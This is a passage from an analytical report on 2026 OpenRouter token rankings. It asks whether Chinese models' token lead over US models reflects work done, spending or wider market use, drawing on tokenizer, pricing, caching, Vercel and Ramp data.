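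New US models also contributed to the reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered the top ten around 25 February with 448 billion tokens, nearly three times Gemini's gain. Only three Chinese models remained on the chart, which left room for six US models, up from the four that NBD probably counted the week before. Part of the 1.27 trillion token rise in the US total therefore came from traffic previously counted under Others.

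### The recovery through a free model

Step 3.5 Flash came out on 1 February, but its free version did not affect the national totals until March. It entered the chart in the week of 2–8 March with about 0.75 trillion tokens, or 70 per cent of the 1.08 trillion rise in the Chinese total. M2.5 gained about 0.32 trillion, which was most of the remainder.

Some of Step's 0.75 trillion tokens had been counted under Others the week before, so the published rise overstates the growth in use. Even so, without this free model, Chinese models would have trailed US models that week, with 3.44 trillion tokens to 3.63 trillion.

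The next week, Step 3.5 Flash (free) grew by another 0.59 trillion tokens, more than the whole rise in the Chinese total. Without it, Chinese models would have been just ahead of US models, with 3.35 trillion tokens against 3.29 trillion. Its usage also stayed high for longer than in a typical launch surge. Around 1 April, it was still in second place with 1.43 trillion tokens.

The main source of growth had changed by then. Lv listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro as the most-used model in the week of 16–22 March. By about 1 April it had 4.39 trillion tokens, three times as many as Step.

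### Qwen3.6 Plus in April

The free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus caused a much larger and shorter surge. Alibaba launched the model on Thursday 2 April. On Saturday it processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a daily record for OpenRouter and almost as much as M2.5 had processed in its first four days.

For the week of 30 March–5 April, CCPIT reported 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models, 3.03 trillion for US models and 27 trillion for the whole platform. Qwen3.6 Plus (free) alone had 4.6 trillion, more than the platform's increase of 4.3 trillion that week.

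The new model also seems to have taken traffic from other Chinese models. Excluding it, the Chinese total fell by 15 per cent, from 9.86 to 8.36 trillion tokens, while the US total rose by less than 1 per cent. Some of that fall may be traffic that was no longer counted because the new model pushed other models off the chart.

The next week, the Chinese total dropped by 7.13 trillion tokens. The free version and Qwen3.6 Plus Preview had together accounted for 6.24 trillion, so most of their traffic must have left the Chinese total unless usage of the other Chinese models had also collapsed. The platform total fell by a similar 6.4 trillion over two weeks. The end of free access would explain these drops if many users stopped instead of paying, but the totals don't show whether or when Alibaba withdrew the offer.

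### Tencent's Hy3 in July

The free version of Tencent's Hy3 had been OpenRouter's most-used model for two weeks when it left the platform in the week of 20–26 July. 宋 credited the free trial with helping the model reach developers, but the paid version's gain in usage made up for only about a third of the free version's loss.

Combined use of the two versions of Hy3 fell by more than 6 trillion tokens. The platform total fell by 4.2 trillion in the same week, so use of other models grew by about 2 trillion. About two thirds of the tokens Hy3 lost were not replaced on OpenRouter. Some users may have moved to another service, but much of the work was probably worth doing only while the model was free.

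Days before the withdrawal, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places and that companies were shifting from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones. The top-ranked model at the time was free, so its rank was poor evidence of what companies would pay for.

Some of the use Hy3 gained through free access lasted. OpenRouter's leaderboard for the week to 15 September still listed the paid version at 4.29 trillion tokens, about 35 per cent of the total for the free and paid versions together before the free version ended. Its successor, Hy4 preview, had 13.6 trillion, and some former Hy3 users may have moved to it. But OpenRouter's total traffic had doubled since July, and Hy3's share of it had fallen from about 19 to 3 per cent.

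## Converting tokens into work done and money spent

The February token totals do not show that Chinese models did more work than US models, and US models almost certainly earned more money. Chinese models led by 40 per cent in the week of 9–15 February. Differences between tokenizers are unlikely to explain that lead, but the number of tokens that models use for the same task varies by far more than 40 per cent. Prices vary even more, with Claude Opus 4.6 costing about 17 times as much per token as MiniMax M2.5.

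### One text, several counts

OpenRouter warns that its token counts for different providers are "not directly comparable", because each count comes from the provider's own tokenizer. Tokenizers alone could explain the Chinese models' lead of 4.12 to 2.94 trillion tokens only if those models split the same text into 40 per cent more tokens than US models did. To explain the following week's lead of 5.16 to 2.70 trillion, they would have had to split it into 91 per cent more.

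The coding service Playcode (2026) ran identical files through several US companies' tokenizers. These are the results for a TypeScript program of 2,888 characters, with calculated counts in italics:

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Relative to GPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 series | *681* | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | *715* | 1.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash series | 789 | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 898 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,178 | 1.73 |

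Playcode had no measured counts for Chinese models, but Gubler (2026) tested the tokenizer of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in *Tokka-Bench*. On program code, it was almost exactly as efficient as the tokenizer used by OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5. Kimi K2 would therefore be near the top of this table, using fewer tokens than Gemini or Claude for the same code.

Correcting for tokenizers could thus make the Chinese lead larger. If all the text were TypeScript, dividing each US model's tokens by its ratio in the table would cut the total for the four US models that NBD probably counted for 16–22 February by 16 per cent, from 2.70 to about 2.26 trillion. If the Chinese tokenizers all matched GPT's, the Chinese total would then be 2.3 times the US total instead of 1.9 times. With the same mix of US models a week earlier, the first reported lead would grow from 1.40 to 1.67 times.

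This is only an illustration, because Gubler's comparison doesn't include M2.5, GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2. But on these assumptions, the Chinese tokenizers would have to produce 67 per cent more tokens than GPT's to cancel even the smaller lead. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) compared ten tokenizers, including DeepSeek's and Qwen's, in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* On code, essays and most other kinds of text, the most and least efficient differed by about 20 to 50 per cent.

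OpenRouter could settle the matter by publishing a second count it already keeps. Summerville reports in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* that OpenRouter measures every request with its own tokenizer, QuadChars, which counts four ordinary English characters as one token and every other character, such as a Chinese one, as one token each.

A new tokenizer can also create a false trend in later weeks. Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer produced 32 to 45 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.6's for comparable text in OpenRouter's logs. Willison found 46 per cent more for a single long prompt. The US total could therefore rise when users moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, even if they sent no more text.

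### Prompts and answers

Most of the tokens in OpenRouter's totals are input to models. Aubakirova and Midha put the average request in late 2025 at over 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 completion tokens, so output made up about 6 per cent of the total. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 prompt tokens.

Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, give separate figures for individual models. They obtained 90 days of OpenRouter usage data, from February to May 2025, and also ran their own tasks with a coding agent, Cline:

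| Model and use | Prompt tokens per request | Completion tokens per request | Completion as a percentage of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenRouter | 28,918 | 620 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenRouter | 7,618 | 322 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, OpenRouter | 7,550 | 771 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agent tasks | 27,268 | 271 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3, agent tasks | 16,512 | 177 | 1.07 |

The median for the models in the OpenRouter data was 11.1 per cent. The percentage is much lower for agents because they resend the earlier text at each step, while the model may reply with only a short command.

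At these early 2025 rates, a trillion tokens equaled about 34 million requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 126 million to DeepSeek V3. In February 2026, Chinese models' lead in requests could have been larger or smaller than their lead in tokens, depending on how long the prompts to each model were by then.

### Reasoning and verbosity

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenRouter counts these reasoning tokens as completion tokens, even if the user never sees them. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) reports about 87,000 reasoning tokens per coding task for GLM-5, 22,000 to 29,000 for MiniMax's M2.7, and none for GPT-5.4-mini, which ran without a reasoning mode.

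US models differ from each other just as widely in how many tokens they use, so reasoning does not necessarily inflate the Chinese totals in particular. When Playcode asked several models to produce the same drawing at their highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used 121,713 output tokens and Gemini 3.7 Flash used 13,863.

Reasoning has a limited direct effect on OpenRouter's totals because completions are a small part of them. If 6 per cent of a model's tokens are completions, doubling their length raises its total by 6 per cent. The effect is larger if the agent includes the extra text in later prompts.

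The number of steps and the amount of text sent at each one matter more. In Ding and colleagues' agent tests, which included finding a pizza shop on a map and summarizing a news article from the web, the average task used:

- 78,480 tokens with DeepSeek V3
- 90,148 tokens with GPT-4o-mini
- 166,232 tokens with Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 877,463 tokens with Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gemini used 11 times as many tokens per task as DeepSeek V3. This ratio is rough because the averages cover different numbers of runs, and the models are a year older than those in use in February. But the two sides completed the same number of tasks in the week of 9–15 February if Chinese models used just 40 per cent more tokens per task than US models. Differences of that size between models are ordinary, and the token totals don't show which side used more tokens per task.

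### Cached input

With prompt caching, a provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts with the same text. Providers charge much less for these cached tokens, 90 per cent less in Anthropic's case, but OpenRouter still counts them in full in its totals.

OpenRouter's *MiniMax M2.5*, the model's own page, lists the effect on prices later in 2026. One of the model's two providers charged $0.30 per million tokens for new input and $0.06 for cached input. Three quarters of the input came from the cache, so customers paid an average of $0.12:

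0.25 × $0.30 + 0.75 × $0.06 = $0.12

At the other provider, 45 per cent of the input came from the cache. The average for the model, weighted by each provider's share of tokens, was about 60 per cent. If completions made up 6 per cent of M2.5's tokens, every 100 tokens consisted of about 56 cached input, 38 new input and 6 output. In those proportions, M2.5's 2.45 trillion tokens for 16–22 February would have included only about 0.9 trillion tokens of new input and 0.15 trillion of output.

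### The price list

Developers set separate prices for input and output. The closest available price records to February give these list prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column applies them to an average OpenRouter request with 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, without caching:

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.0023 |
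| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 3.20 | $0.0073 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 | $0.0400 |

The M2.5 prices are for MiniMax's own service and come from LiteLLM, a program for managing access to models. Summerville confirms the Opus 4.6 prices and notes that Anthropic kept them for Opus 4.7. The GLM-5 prices are from LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.6 vs GLM-5 Comparison* (14 March 2026).

NBD reported an input price of $0.30 for GLM-5, compared with $1.00 in the table. LLM Stats lists the lowest price from any provider, so $0.30 was no longer available by mid-March, if it ever was. A provider may have offered a discount in February, or NBD may have used M2.5's price, which is also $0.30. Without a February price list, $1.00 is the safer figure.

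### A worked example in dollars

A blended price is the average price per million tokens across input and output, weighted by use. If *s* is the share of tokens that are output, then:

blended price = (1 − *s*) × input price + *s* × output price

CodeSOTA calculated averages for each developer in April, $0.42 for MiniMax and $7.78 for Anthropic. On the leaderboard saved around 22 February, M2.5 had 2.83 trillion tokens and Opus 4.6 had 0.628 trillion. At CodeSOTA's prices, that comes to:

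- 2.83 million × $0.42 = $1.2 million for M2.5
- 0.628 million × $7.78 = $4.9 million for Opus 4.6

Each line starts with the token count in millions of millions, because the prices are per million tokens. Opus 4.6 would have brought in four times as much money as M2.5 from less than a quarter as many tokens.

These prices are April averages for all of a developer's models, applied to one model in February, and they are probably too high. At list prices, M2.5 would cost $0.42 per million tokens if 13 per cent of its tokens were output, and Opus 4.6 would cost $7.78 if 14 per cent were. The real output shares were probably about half as large, which would lower both prices, and neither price appears to include the discount for cached input.

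The amounts that OpenRouter's customers actually paid for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the length of the prompt. Summerville gives them per million of OpenRouter's own tokens. Dividing by the number of Claude tokens per OpenRouter token gives approximate prices for the tokens in the rankings:

| Prompt length, in OpenRouter tokens | Price per million OpenRouter tokens | Price per million Claude tokens |
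|---|---|---|
| under 2,000 | $14.60 | *$13.15* |
| 2,000–10,000 | $6.65 | *$6.65* |
| 10,000–25,000 | $3.82 | *$3.35* |
| 25,000–50,000 | $2.25 | *$1.89* |
| 50,000–128,000 | $1.66 | *$1.33* |
| over 128,000 | $1.29 | *$0.99* |

Longer prompts cost less per token because more of the text comes from the cache and the answers are short. For prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median answer was 108 tokens long.

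Summerville's figures come from users who later switched to Opus 4.7, so they may not match all Opus 4.6 traffic, but most of that traffic was agentic coding, which usually has long prompts. At $0.99 to $3.35 per million tokens, Opus 4.6's tokens for the week cost between $0.6 million and $2.1 million. The same correction for M2.5, using the cached prices above and 6 per cent output, gives about $0.20 per million tokens, or $0.56 million for the week.

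| Prices used | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 as a multiple of M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSOTA's April averages | $1.2 million | $4.9 million | 4.1 |
| Estimated prices after caching | $0.56 million | $0.6–2.1 million | 1.1–3.8 |

M2.5 had 4.5 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 earned more if its price per token was more than 4.5 times as high. Its list prices were 17 times as high for input and 21 times as high for output. Opus 4.6 therefore very probably earned more, but $4.9 million is not reliable enough to quote as its revenue.

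### Shares of spending

CodeSOTA and the brokerage CLSA have both estimated spending across the whole platform. CodeSOTA multiplied each developer's tokens by an average price, based on OpenRouter's catalogue and the mix of models that apps used. In the four weeks to mid-April, Anthropic had 12.3 per cent of the tokens and an estimated 45.8 per cent of the spending. Eastmoney's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026) reports CLSA's estimates for January and September, which are based on OpenRouter's data. CLSA's token shares cover the leading models of each country's developers. The article doesn't explain how CLSA calculated spending.

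In percentages, with sums of CodeSOTA's figures in italics:

| Period | Estimate | Chinese share of tokens | Chinese share of dollars | US share of tokens | US share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | CLSA | 22 | 6 | 65 | 94 |
| Four weeks to mid-April | CodeSOTA | 52 | *22* | *37* | *78* |
| September | CLSA | 65 | 30 | 31 | 70 |

February falls between the first two rows, so Chinese models probably had between 6 and 22 per cent of spending when news outlets reported that they had overtaken US models. Even in September, they had less than half the US share of spending, despite having twice the US share of tokens.

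CLSA found that Chinese models cost about 80 per cent less per token than leading US ones. Dividing CodeSOTA's dollar shares by its token shares also gives a discount of 80 per cent.

Estimates of the amount spent differ widely. CodeSOTA's shares and prices imply an average of $2.10 per million tokens across the platform in April. In late September, when weekly traffic was 146 trillion tokens, CLSA put spending on the platform's models at over $1.5 billion a year, or about $0.20 per million tokens. Falling prices can't explain most of that tenfold gap. According to CLSA, weekly spending on Chinese models had grown 27-fold since the start of the year and their tokens 67-fold, which implies that their average price fell by about 60 per cent.

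Much of the rest is probably due to CodeSOTA's use of catalogue prices, which don't allow for caching. Free models are another likely source of error. The free version of Qwen3.6 Plus processed 4.6 trillion tokens in one week, almost half of the 9.71 trillion that CodeSOTA counted for Qwen over four weeks, yet CodeSOTA valued all of Qwen's tokens at an average of $0.77 per million. If that average doesn't account for free use, the Chinese share of dollars spent in April was below 22 per cent.

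OpenRouter's revenue gives a third estimate of total customer spending. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, put the company's annualized revenue at $140 million in July and its fee at about 5 per cent of what customers spend. If all the revenue came from that fee, customers were spending $2.8 billion a year, nearly twice CLSA's figure for two months later. Because the dollar totals differ this much, the shares of spending are more reliable than any of them.

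### Do tokens show commercial value?

NBD argued that token use reflects commercial value better than the number of users. This is partly right, because a user count gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and a developer who runs agents all day, though the developer usually pays far more. Developers also pay by the token, so for one model with stable prices and similar prompts, more tokens mean more revenue.

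The argument fails when the models have different prices, as Chinese and US models do. CodeSOTA's figures put Anthropic fourth by tokens, behind Google, Xiaomi and Qwen, but first by dollars. OpenAI was fifth by tokens and second by dollars. StepFun, whose free model had been among the most used in March, had 4.8 per cent of the tokens and 0.4 per cent of the dollars.

Token counts can be a poor guide to spending, even for a single model. Opus 4.6 customers on OpenRouter paid 11 times as much per token for the shortest prompts as for the longest. Tencent's Hy3 processed trillions of tokens in July but earned nothing from them because it was free.

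Asplund reported that OpenRouter's income per token had fallen by about 60 per cent since March because customers were using cheaper models. The size of the fall is doubtful, because Asplund's other estimates would mean that income per token had hardly changed. Asplund estimated that revenue grew by 29 per cent a month for four months, or 2.8-fold in total, while token volume nearly tripled.

### Choosing a measure

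The right measure depends on the claim:

| Measure | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | the amount of text that models processed | work completed, revenue |
| Requests | how often software called a model | the size of each job |
| Completed tasks | work done, if the tasks are comparable | revenue, number of users |
| Spending | what customers paid and which developers earned it | use of free models |
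| Users | how many people a model reaches | how much each person uses it |

NBD's totals support only claims of the first kind. OpenRouter now ranks the leading models for each type of task by share of spending, which can support claims about money. It also publishes the typical cost of a coding-agent session, which is closer to the price of a piece of work than the price of a token is.

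## Judging how far OpenRouter stands for the wider market

NBD's totals for February are weak evidence about anything beyond OpenRouter. Chinese models had no comparable lead at the time on Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar US service. Even on OpenRouter, US companies used US models more than Chinese ones until March. Chinese models may have processed more tokens than US models worldwide, but the evidence for that is heavy use inside China, almost none of which passes through OpenRouter.

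### Three claims

Coverage of the February totals mixes three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Chinese models led on OpenRouter | a count of all the platform's traffic by country |
| Chinese models led among developers who can switch freely | similar results from several services that offer many models |
| Chinese models led worldwide | tokens from every channel, counted by one rule and sorted by the model's developer |

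NBD's totals leave out about 44 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of 16–22 February, so it is uncertain whether Chinese models had overtaken US models that month even on OpenRouter. CGTN based its worldwide claim on OpenRouter data alone.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter warns that its rankings describe "not the whole market and not usage on a model provider's own API", the interface through which a developer sells direct access to its models. Yicai Global adds cloud platforms, consumer apps, web products and models that customers run on their own machines. Each omission probably hides more of one country's traffic than the other's:

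| Missing traffic | Models it probably undercounts more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own interfaces, outside China | US | customers who want only Claude or GPT can buy it directly |
| Cloud services, outside China | US | the largest ones belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google |
| Consumer apps, outside China | US | ChatGPT is the most popular |
| Interfaces, clouds and apps inside China | Chinese | Chinese companies supply most of them |
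| Privately run models | Chinese | most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese |

The gap in direct sales partly reflects which developers need an intermediary. OpenRouter's fee of about 5 per cent is worth paying for developers who compare models or change them often, but a developer who has settled on one model can avoid it by buying directly from the model's maker. OpenRouter therefore has a disproportionate share of developers who switch models, and they are the most likely to try a new Chinese one.

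Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for example, was the second-largest public app on OpenRouter in mid-September. Programmers who want to use it with Claude can connect to Anthropic directly, in which case OpenRouter doesn't count their tokens. Those who connect it to OpenRouter are more likely to want another company's model.

Some Chinese developers still had trouble getting their models onto cloud services in the summer. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 in return for a share of the revenue. OpenRouter already listed the model.

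By contrast, OpenRouter's figures understate the use of Chinese models when companies run them privately. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1 model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Nolan, and uses it for document reviews that previously ran on Claude. The legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. If these companies run the models on their own or rented servers, OpenRouter counts none of the tokens. A tally by developer would also class both models as American, as it would Cursor's Composer 2.

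Downloads give a rough idea of how popular Chinese models are with people who might run them privately. According to a press report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), Chinese models made up 41.4 per cent of generative model downloads on Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. That was 5 percentage points more than the US share. But a company can download a model once and process billions of tokens with it, or never use it.

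### OpenRouter's scale

OpenRouter handled 20.4 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 March 2026, equal to about 2 per cent of weekly consumption in China alone. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, announced that month that the country's daily consumption had passed 140 trillion tokens, or 980 trillion a week.

Yang set this figure beside volumes from the largest companies. Converted to a daily rate, they compare with OpenRouter as follows:

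| Source of the tokens | Period | Trillions per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 16–22 February 2026 | 2.0 |
| OpenRouter | 16–22 March 2026 | 2.9 |
| All use in China | March 2026 | over 140 |
| ByteDance's Doubao | April 2026 | over 120 |
| Google, through its interfaces for developers | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 14 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | about 8.6 |
| Microsoft | first half of 2025 | about 2.8 |

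The Microsoft figure may be too high. Yang gives a total of over 500 trillion tokens for the half-year and attributes it to Microsoft's July 2025 earnings call. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so the total may cover twelve months instead of six, which would halve the daily rate to 1.4 trillion.

The companies and the Chinese government count different things. Liu's figure covers consumption in China, whichever company developed the model. Google's figure covers customers worldwide but excludes Google's consumer products. Google's and OpenAI's totals also include requests that OpenRouter forwards to them, so adding the rows would count some tokens twice.

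Yang attributes most of Doubao's volume to AI-generated video and says one video can take tens of millions of tokens. At 10 million, one video uses as many tokens as about 1,600 average OpenRouter requests. A country that makes many videos can therefore have a huge token total without doing more writing or programming.

Even so, OpenRouter handles so few tokens by comparison that the February lead is weak evidence about worldwide use. Chinese models were ahead by 2.46 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 February. At the rates in the table, Google's developer interfaces process that many in about four hours and Doubao in half an hour, so a small change in either company's traffic would outweigh the lead.

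The Chinese figures make a worldwide Chinese lead in tokens plausible. Doubao alone had more than five times the combined volume of Google's and OpenAI's developer traffic in the table. None of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, and Doubao, which supplied most of China's tokens, was not among the four Chinese models behind NBD's total. To settle whether China leads worldwide, someone would have to add the tokens from ChatGPT, Google's consumer products and other US services, and decide how to count video.

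Yang also describes fast growth in models that Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government bodies run on their own equipment. Public usage rankings don't include these models.

Comparisons of scale need figures from the same month. OpenRouter's traffic reached 210 trillion tokens in the week ended 22 November, or 30 trillion a day. Dividing that by China's March figure would give 21 per cent, which is probably too high, because China's consumption had grown more than a thousandfold since early 2024 and is unlikely to have stopped growing in March.

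### Where the users are

Aubakirova and Midha found that the United States accounted for 47.17 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and China for 6.01 per cent. NBD rounded these figures and mistakenly reported them as shares of users.

The study's data end in November 2025, and OpenRouter's weekly traffic had almost doubled by mid-February. The largest shares were:

| Country | Share of tokens, per cent |
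|---|---|
| United States | 47.17 |
| Singapore | 9.21 |
| Germany | 7.51 |
| China | 6.01 |
| South Korea | 2.88 |

Aubakirova and Midha assigned each account to a country by its billing location, because the location data attached to requests were imprecise or anonymized. They acknowledge that some people use third-party billing or a shared account, and that a large company may pay in one country for staff in many. Singapore has about 6 million people, so much of its 9 per cent share probably comes from companies that pay there but work elsewhere.

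The study's tables are also slightly inconsistent. The US and Canadian shares add up to 49.07 per cent, but the figure for North America is 47.22 per cent. The gap is too small to affect the argument, but it shows that the shares are not accurate to two decimal places.

The location data are still good enough to test whether users in China produced the February lead. At a 6 per cent share, accounts billed in China used about 0.84 trillion of the 13.95 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 February. If all those tokens went to the charted Chinese models, removing them cuts the Chinese total from 5.16 to 4.32 trillion, still well above the US total of 2.70 trillion. For 9–15 February, the same calculation leaves 3.39 trillion for the Chinese models and 2.94 trillion for the US models.

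A stricter test counts all of Singapore's traffic as Chinese too, which raises the share to 15 per cent. The Chinese total for 16–22 February then falls to 3.04 trillion tokens and stays ahead, but the total for 9–15 February falls to 2.28 trillion and is no longer ahead. Both tests assume that the 2025 shares still held. They are deliberately unfavourable to the Chinese lead because they remove Chinese-billed tokens only from the Chinese side. Most use of Chinese models on OpenRouter came from outside China.

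Language use also suggests that little of OpenRouter's traffic comes from China. English made up 82.87 per cent of tokens in the study and simplified Chinese 4.95 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the billing data, because a programmer in Beijing may send mostly code and English instructions.

Asia's share of weekly spending on OpenRouter, however, rose from about 13 to 31 per cent over the period that Aubakirova and Midha studied. North America accounted for less than half of spending for most of that time. Anyone who needs the February user mix would need to ask OpenRouter for that month's shares rather than rely on those from 2025.

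### US companies and Chinese models

US companies on OpenRouter were using Chinese models heavily by February, but not yet more than US ones. In July, CNBC reported that Chinese models' share of the tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter had been above 30 per cent in every week since 8 February. Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* reproduces the passage, which gives these shares:

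| Period | Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens, per cent |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5 |
| Average for the 12 months before 8 February 2026 | 11 |
| Each week from 8 February to about the start of July 2026 | over 30 |
| Highest week in that period | 46 |

The start date, Sunday 8 February, almost exactly matches the first reported Chinese lead. The charts in Aubakirova and Midha's study also start their weeks on Sundays, so CNBC's first week is probably 8–14 February, one day earlier than NBD's.

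A share between 30 and 46 per cent is also close to the charted Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens, which was 34 and 37 per cent in NBD's two weeks. US companies seem to have used Chinese models in much the same proportion as the platform's other customers, which again counts against the idea that users in China caused the lead.

Wallstreetcn, also using OpenRouter's data, reported that Chinese models first passed US models among US companies in March. It put their share at 63 per cent in the first week of July and at a "record" of about 58 per cent later that month. The 58 per cent is probably an average over several weeks, since a record can't be lower than an earlier value in the same series. Both figures are well above CNBC's peak of 46 per cent, perhaps because CNBC's data ended before the July jump.

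The March date is compatible with the peak CNBC reported only if some of the tokens went to models that were neither Chinese nor US, or that OpenRouter could not classify. If Chinese models had 46 per cent of the tokens or less, they could be ahead of US models only if these other models had at least 8 per cent.

July's figures may also include a lot of free use, since Tencent's free Hy3 accounted for about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens in the middle of that month. If US companies used it as much as everyone else did, the 58 per cent overstates what they were willing to pay for.

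The percentages in the CNBC report cover only companies that use OpenRouter, and such companies are unusual. Quartz (2026) nevertheless opened its account of the report by saying that US companies in general were turning to Chinese models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses payment data from Ramp's business customers, which are mostly in the United States. In June, 5.8 per cent of the customers that spent money on AI paid for a platform offering many models, up from 4.5 per cent in January.

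The median company in that small group spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business. A few per cent of companies could therefore account for a much larger share of tokens. But their choices don't represent those of the other 94 per cent, which mostly deal directly with US developers. In July, 43.5 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.7 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Nolan.

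### Vercel's gateway

Vercel, a US company that hosts websites and web applications, runs a service much like OpenRouter, with hundreds of models available through one interface. Its traffic is therefore a good test of whether Chinese models led among developers who can switch freely. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams and found that Google's models handled the most tokens, while customers spent the most on Anthropic's.

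Chinese models did not lead on Vercel's AI Gateway in February. The company's *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026) describes developers' shares as changing slowly from February to April. In April, Google had nearly 40 per cent of tokens and all open-weight models together had 11 per cent. The four Chinese models in NBD's total were open-weight, so their combined share on Vercel was at most 11 per cent in April, and it could not have been much higher in February because shares changed slowly.

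The change came in May, with DeepSeek V4:

| Month in 2026 | DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens, per cent | Its place |
|---|---|---|
| April | under 1 | – |
| May | 17 | third |
| June | 22.6 | third |
| July | above Google's share | second |

US models nevertheless kept a majority of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in June. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 32 per cent of that month's tokens and puts Google slightly ahead of DeepSeek, so Anthropic and Google together had at least 54.6 per cent. On OpenRouter, the charted Chinese models already had more than four times as many tokens as the charted US ones in the week of 1–7 June.

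Because of their low prices, Chinese models also brought in less revenue on Vercel than their token counts suggest. Open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of tokens in June but under 4 per cent of spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reported that their share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6 per cent, mainly because of Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

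Vercel is no more representative than OpenRouter. Its customers build web products, while agents and coding tools dominate OpenRouter's list of public apps. The comparison shows that two services selling largely the same models can have different countries in the lead at the same time. A claim about all developers who can switch models would need data from both services and from other gateways, weighted by size.

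### OpenRouter as an early indicator

The investor Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, called OpenRouter "the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating", after the company that measures US television audiences. Unlike surveys, OpenRouter records what developers actually run, every day and across competing companies. But its figures cover whoever chooses to use it, rather than a sample selected, like Nielsen's households, to resemble the whole audience.

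Aubakirova and Midha also called OpenRouter's scale and diversity "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics". Three of the study's five authors worked for OpenRouter. The study's limitations section is more cautious, describing the data as a partial view that leaves out company systems and locally run models, and the results as indicative.

Tunguz (2026), another investor, makes a more modest case, accepting that open models are still a fraction of all AI use but arguing that their growth on OpenRouter suggests developers are increasingly willing to send them real work. On this view, the growth matters even if the level of open-model use on OpenRouter is unrepresentative, because the people who switch first may show what others will do later.

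Some later events support that. Quartz reported that the AI company Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek in June, and that its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected to save millions of dollars within months. Vercel's Harpreet Arora told CNBC that GLM-5.2's daily tokens grew about 27-fold in its first full week on the gateway, while the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. Tokens per customer therefore fell by about two thirds, which suggests that many of the new customers were only trying it out.

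The timing is less convincing. Vercel's shift towards Chinese models came about three months after NBD's February weeks, and DeepSeek V4, which caused the shift, was not yet available in February. OpenRouter's unbroken Chinese lead began on 27 April, so the two services moved almost together in the spring. OpenRouter moved well before Vercel in February but only just before it in April, and two cases are too few to show how far ahead it usually moves.

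Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argues against treating OpenRouter as representative of the wider market. In Ramp's data, businesses that use platforms offering many models are "a small and highly selected group of firms", and their growth had not reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic by August. Anthropic gained more business customers in July than any other developer. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from later in the year, put the group at 6.4 per cent of AI-spending businesses and 3.6 per cent of all businesses on Ramp. Kharazian argues that the figure for open models is probably lower still, because the platforms also sell closed ones.

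Ramp's measure can undercount the use of Chinese models. It detects payments to particular platforms, so it misses a company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers. It also counts businesses, while OpenRouter counts tokens, and a few heavy users can change a token total without changing the number of businesses. Kharazian's data are therefore strong evidence that US businesses had not moved broadly to Chinese models, but they can't show how much work the early adopters had moved.

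OpenRouter is most useful as an early indicator of which new models developers are trying. Figures from Vercel or Ramp can then show whether other customers follow. In February, they had not. The shares in Vercel's figures were barely moving, and only about one in twenty of the businesses in Ramp's data that spent on AI used a platform like OpenRouter.
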